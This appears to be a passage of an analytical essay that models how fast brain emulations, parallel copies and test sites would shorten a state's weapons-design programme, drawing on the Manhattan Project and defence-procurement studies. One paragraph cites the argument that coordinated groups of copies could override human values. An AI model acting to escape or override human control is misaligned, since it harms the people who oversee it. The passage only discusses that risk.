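|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 20 months | 41.7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 20 months | 9.7 years |
| 24 | 20 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 20 months | 1.7 years |

A thousand copies at human speed would also need 42 years, because only one of them at a time could work on the chain.

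Design and testing take equally long at s = 24, because each round needs two years of thinking at human speed and one month of testing. At lower speeds most of the calendar time goes to thinking, and at higher speeds most goes to tests. Doubling the speed from s saves 20/s years, so going from 5 to 10 saves four years, from 24 to 48 saves ten months, and from 240 to 480 saves one month. Any increase beyond s = 1,000 saves at most 15 days.

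The state with two million H100-equivalents would need 42 years with emulations at human speed, 11.9 years at s = 3.9, 2.9 years at s = 32, and 2.0 years if it used the whole stock to run one emulation at s = 118. Memory-bound hardware can run emulations up to about four times faster without running fewer of them, and this speedup saves 30 of the 42 years.

The 20 rounds and the one-month test are invented. *A Streamlined Approach to Weapon Systems Research, Development & Acquisition*, a report to the US Department of Defense, puts the average time to field a major American weapon system at 16 to 18 years. That figure also covers budgeting, trials and production, and it doesn't show how much of the time goes to design. If thinking took up half of a 17-year programme, the programme would still take eight and a half years with infinitely fast designers.

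### Thinking more before each test

The formula sets design at two thinking-years per round at any speed. A fast designer could think longer and so need fewer tests. If an emulation at s = 1,000 spends 20 thinking-years on each design, a round lasts 38 days instead of 31, and the extra thought saves time overall if it removes more than about 18% of the rounds. At s = 5, the same change would lengthen a round from 5.8 months to 49, so it would have to remove 88% of the rounds. Speed beyond s = 24 therefore shortens a programme more than the table shows, provided that thought can replace tests, which it can't do where designers lack a measurement that only a test can supply.

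Designers can also start the next design before the test ends by guessing the result. In each round, this saves at most the design time or the test time, whichever is shorter. At s = 24, where each takes a month, a designer who always guessed right would finish in 21 months instead of 40. The most a designer could save per round is one month out of 5.8 at s = 5, and 17.5 hours at s = 1,000. A wrong guess wastes some of the state's computing, but the owner can remove its effects from the designer's mind by restoring the copy saved before the guess.

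### Several variants in each test

Twenty rounds may be only an average, with many failures in it. Suppose the programme has to solve four problems one after another, and any single design has a 20% chance of solving the current one. Each problem then takes five tries on average, which gives the 20 rounds. If staff can test k different designs at the same time, a round fails only when all k fail, and the average number of rounds falls to

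rounds = 4 / (1 − 0.8ᵏ).

Two variants per test reduce it to 11.1, three to 8.2 and ten to 4.5. It cannot fall below four, because the problems come in order. The next table shows the programme's length in years, assuming the state has enough emulations to prepare all the variants at once.

| Speed factor (s) | 1 variant per test | 3 variants | 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 17.1 | 9.3 |
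| 5 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

At human speed, ten copies save 32 years. They also save time at s = 1,000, where more speed would save almost none, because they reduce the number of rounds and therefore the months of testing.

Part of this gain comes from the additional tests, and a single emulation could get that part too. On the state's two million processors, one emulation at s = 118 needs 2.0 years if it sends one design to each test, and 1.0 year if it writes five designs in turn before each test. Ten emulations at s = 32, with one design each, need about 0.65 years, or eight months. They finish sooner because ten emulations sharing the processors produce more thinking-years than one using them all.

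The calculation also assumes ten places to test. With only one, testing ten variants would take ten months per round, and the programme would be no shorter than if the designers had tried them one by one. The programme would also gain little from ten copies of one person who all made the same mistake, so the variants should come from emulations of different people if the state has scanned more than one.

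### Where speed wins and where copies do

The choice between refining one design and trying several also arises in project management. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* compares trial and error, in which a team adjusts its course as information arrives, with "selectionism", in which independent teams pursue several approaches and the manager picks the best afterwards. The paper simulates both as searches across a rugged landscape. One fast emulation suits trial and error, and a group of copies suits selectionism.

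Copies win when they cut the number of rounds by a larger factor than they lengthen each round. Let D be the thinking-years of serial design in a round and t the length of the test in years. Going from one emulation at s = 118 to ten at s = 32 lengthens a round by a factor of

(D/32 + t) / (D/118 + t).

This is close to 1 if the test takes most of the time, and about 3.6 if thinking does. One emulation at s = 118 refining a single design finishes before ten copies that each prepare a variant if the ratio of thinking time to waiting time, D/t, is above the threshold in the table below.

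| Effect of ten variants on the number of rounds | Copies at s = 32 | Copies at s = 3.9 | Copies at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many rounds | 71 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 times fewer, as in the example | copies always win | 16 | 3.6 |

Against copies at human speed, the fast emulation becomes the better choice once a round's design takes between one and four times as long, at human speed, as its test. Against copies at s = 32, it does so only at a ratio of about 70, or never. These thresholds somewhat favour the slow copies, because the fast emulation could prepare ten variants itself. It would finish each set of ten sooner than ten copies at s = 3.9 or s = 1, but later than ten copies at s = 32. Slow copies keep an advantage in design only if they think of approaches that the fast mind would miss.

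The next table applies the model to three programmes of 20 rounds, with the same stock of processors and at most ten places to test. In the calculation programme, each test only reveals the next error, so extra variants don't help. In the other two, extra variants reduce the number of rounds as before, and the fast emulation writes its own variants one after another.

| Programme | Design per round | Test | Thinking to waiting | One at s = 118 | Ten at s = 32 | A hundred at s = 3.9 |
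|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly calculation and software | 2 years | 1 day | 730 | 0.40 years | 1.3 years | 10.3 years |
| Mostly search among uncertain routes | 2 years | 1 month | 24 | 1.0 years | 0.65 years | 2.7 years |
| Mostly building and testing | 1 month | 6 months | 1/6 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |

The single fast mind has the advantage in calculation and software. Ten copies would finish sooner only if they cut the number of rounds more than threefold. That is possible if the work divides into independent parts, but unlikely if each error shows up only after the previous one is fixed.

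Ten moderately fast emulations shorten the programme most when it must search among uncertain routes. A hundred slower ones do worse because the tests can take only ten designs, which leaves ninety copies with nothing to design.

When building and testing take most of the time, how the hardware is divided hardly matters. All three divisions take 2.3 years, and ten copies at human speed would take 2.6. The programme's length depends much more on how many variants the staff can build and test at once, since with one test site it takes ten years in every column. A state in that position should spend money on test sites before buying more processors.

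### The Manhattan Project's parallel routes

The American project to build the atomic bomb is the standard example of a hurried programme that tried several methods at once. In May 1942 its leaders supported five methods of producing the fissile material and expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, four of them reached production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Two methods were favourites in December 1941, and the production plant for one of them was cancelled less than a year later.

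*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses the Manhattan Project to study how managers pursue several methods at once. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned in 1942 that unforeseeable delays might make the methods differ by six months or a year in reaching production. Anyone who dropped one early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, hoped the scientists knew how much material a bomb would need to within 25 or 50%, but they told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

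Groves therefore built plants for several methods while research on them continued, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos worked mainly on a favoured design, with a small backup effort and a still smaller long-term one. This approach nearly failed in 1944, when the production methods were behind schedule and measurements on the first samples from a new plant showed that the favoured design could not use one of the two materials. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, moved most of its people to the backup design within two weeks. The project also took up a production method it had passed over at the start, had a plant built for it on a 90-day schedule, and began to combine methods that had been competing.

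Lenfle concludes that trying several approaches in parallel lets managers not only pick a winner but also shift resources, combine approaches and add new ones. He attributes the Manhattan Project's use of parallel approaches to urgency, and thinks that with more time its leaders would have done more basic research first, which would probably have delayed the bomb by years.

No amount of earlier thought could have replaced the measurement that ruled out the favoured design, because it needed material from a plant that didn't exist until late 1943. A fast emulation might have prepared the backup more thoroughly, or seen sooner that the methods could be combined, but it couldn't have told Groves which plants he could safely leave out. The plants were slow to build, and he built several at once because he didn't have time to try them one after another.

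Emulations would, however, make such a change of course easier. When Oppenheimer stopped work on the failing route, he insisted that the project be able to resume it at any time within the next month without losing more than a month, in case the measurements were wrong. Essential people therefore had to remain available. An owner of emulations could store the whole team and wake it if work on the route resumed, and nobody would have forgotten anything or taken another job.

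One famous success is weak evidence about parallel routes in general, because failed projects are studied less. Economists at RAND studied parallel development in the 1950s and found that the benefit of extra routes fell quickly beyond three or four. The model gives a roughly similar result, as three variants remove about 12 of the 20 rounds and the next seven remove fewer than four.

Lenfle and a colleague argue, in a paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), that the Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missile projects both combined trial and error with parallel trials. They also report that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project really worked.

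### What buying time costs

*The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Peck and Scherer, 1962), the classic account of what a state pays to have a weapon sooner, draws on case studies of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial developments. In Peck and Scherer's account, a manager can save time by assigning more talent, starting later steps before earlier tests have yielded everything useful, or pursuing several approaches at once. All three cost more money, and each addition of talent helps less than the last. The manager should keep buying time until saving another month would cost more than having the weapon a month earlier is worth, so the more valuable the weapon, the faster the programme should go.

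*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) compares the cost of running every approach at once with the cost of spreading them over 25 periods and stopping at the first success. Running them all at once costs about 1.4 times as much if a state wants a 50% chance of success, three times as much for 95%, and 4.3 times as much for 99%. These ratios leave out learning between attempts, which would favour spreading them out.

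General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer takes him to have meant overheads, the buildings and staff that have to be paid for longer when a programme is slow. Peck and Scherer accepted that going slowly enough raises costs in this way, but held that past a certain pace, going faster raises them too.

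For a state that runs emulations, Schriever may be right over a wide range of test costs. Two million H100s at $2 an hour cost $35 billion a year, or $2.9 billion a month. A single fast emulation that tests one design at a time takes two years and uses about $70 billion of computing. Ten emulations with ten variants per test finish in eight months and use $23 billion of computing, though they need about 45 tests instead of 20. The ten-emulation plan is therefore cheaper unless each extra test costs more than about $1.9 billion. Renting out the processors while the designers wait would narrow the gap, since the single emulation spends about 83% of the programme waiting for tests.

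Forecasts of development cost for the twelve weapons programmes that Peck and Scherer studied were off by 220% on average. Williamson notes in an article on defence procurement that they also found that programmes further behind schedule tended to overrun their budgets by more. This fits Schriever's view but doesn't prove it, because a hard problem makes a programme both late and expensive.

### Speed in a race between states

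Hanson thinks races favour fast emulations, but on Overcoming Bias he adds that things other than thinking speed may limit how quickly a project finishes. In the model, this exception can be large. A state with a two-year lead needs s = 120 to finish before its rivals catch up if it tests one design at a time, but only s = 5.5 if it tests ten variants at once. The LessWrong post puts the ceiling for present hardware at about five. At that ceiling, the state would finish two months too late with ten variants per test and almost eight years too late with single designs.

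Ten test sites are, however, easier for a rival to spot than one. A state that cares about secrecy may prefer to think longer and test less, which strengthens the case for a few fast emulations.

Hanson also argues, in his book's chapter on growth, that running emulations faster than humans should not much increase economic growth. He attributes the rapid growth of an emulation economy to stronger competition, the greater importance of computers and, above all, factories that can make workers as quickly as they make other capital. This is consistent with what he says about races, because faster thinking shortens a single chain of work, such as a design, but doesn't make a factory's machines run faster. Speed would therefore help a state most with its first working weapon. For mass production, new plants and enough copies to staff them would be more useful.

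Another doubt is whether thinking speed limits invention at all. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), Jeff Kaufman recalls first hearing of emulation as a teenager and thinking that speed was not a major obstacle to good ideas. He later came to believe that his early list of consequences (speed, backups and space travel) undersold emulation. His earlier view still has some merit for programmes that are mostly building and testing, where speed gives almost no gain in the model.

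In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider the risk to everyone, and speed matters to them mainly because it affects the pace of change. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would be slower then and its impact more gradual. In the model, a state whose first emulations can't exceed five times human speed needs years to complete its design programme, during which rivals may notice and respond. A state that starts at s = 1,000 may finish in months.

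They also expect emulation to destabilise relations between states if computing is easy to steal. A state that took over a rival's processors could run its own emulations faster, or run more of them, without buying more hardware. A state that copied one of its rival's trained designers would get the design and the memory of every failed attempt, and could run that designer on its own computers the same week. This danger exists whether the rival runs one copy or a hundred, though a lone fast designer who has done all the work knows more than any single member of a large group.

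Shulman argues that self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls superorganisms, could gain enough capacity and coordination to override human values, though they might also help states coordinate with one another. A state planning a weapons programme might value such a workforce for its loyalty, which would also give its rivals reason to fear it. Hanson expects emulations to dread the destruction of war even though they needn't fear death. He also finds strong central rulers more feasible in their world, partly because a leader can run faster than everyone else. That speed would help a ruler in a crisis where hours matter and decisions don't have to wait for a test to finish.

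### A few fast designers and many copies at the tests

A state could run a few designers as fast as possible and send human-speed copies to the test sites. There the copies could answer questions at any hour, read results as they come in and settle small problems that would otherwise wait for the designers. If the designers prepare ten variants per test, the programme takes about 4.5 rounds. The copies would then save 31 days in all if they shorten each month-long test by a week, which is a guess.

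Those 31 days are a much larger share of the programme at high speed. With designers at s = 5, the programme takes 2.2 years without the copies, and the copies shorten it by 4%. With ten designers at s = 1,000, it takes 140 days without the copies, and the copies shorten it by 22%.

The number of processors a human-speed copy needs relative to a designer also changes. On the figures used for memory-bound hardware, a designer at s = 5 needs 25,000 processors and a copy needs 20,000. Ten designers would leave room for 87 copies on the state's stock, or eight or nine at each test site, and the state has few better uses for that capacity. At s = 5 the state could also do without some of the copies, because the designers have little to do during the tests and could slow down and attend in person.

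A designer running at s = 1,000 needs five million processors, as many as 250 human-speed copies, if signal delay allows that speed. The state therefore does best with very few designers. One designer writing ten variants in turn would need 7.3 days per round, and the programme would take 169 days. Adding nine designers would cut that to 140 days but require 45 million more processors. Assigning a hundred human-speed copies to the tests instead would cut it to 138 days and require only two million more.

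Future chips will probably have more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory, which would increase the hardware needed for the copies relative to the designers. But the gap is more than twentyfold, so the conclusion would hold even if chips changed considerably.

One emulation and its copies can do both jobs. When the designer finishes a set of variants, the owner can store it, make ten copies and assign one to each test at human speed. When a variant works, the copy that watched the test moves to the fast hardware and becomes the next designer, remembering both the design and the test. The other nine write reports and go into storage. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, mentions temporary copies that run fast and then retire at slow speed, and Hanson thinks slow retirement would be very cheap, but for a memory-bound emulation storage is cheaper.

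At s = 1,000, storing the designer during a month-long test also spares it 83 subjective years of waiting, in which it would drift away from its colleagues. Los Alamos kept its groups together with a weekly meeting of the scientific staff, which Groves valued more for morale than for information. Weekly meetings could also work at s = 5, where they would be five subjective weeks apart. At s = 1,000 they would be 19 subjective years apart, so meetings would have to be held after tests instead of weekly, with every designer either attending at human speed or stored.

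At s = 1,000, with a hundred copies at the tests, the designer's processors would be busy for only about a quarter of each round. The state could use them to run four such programmes in rotation if it had enough test sites and staff for all four.
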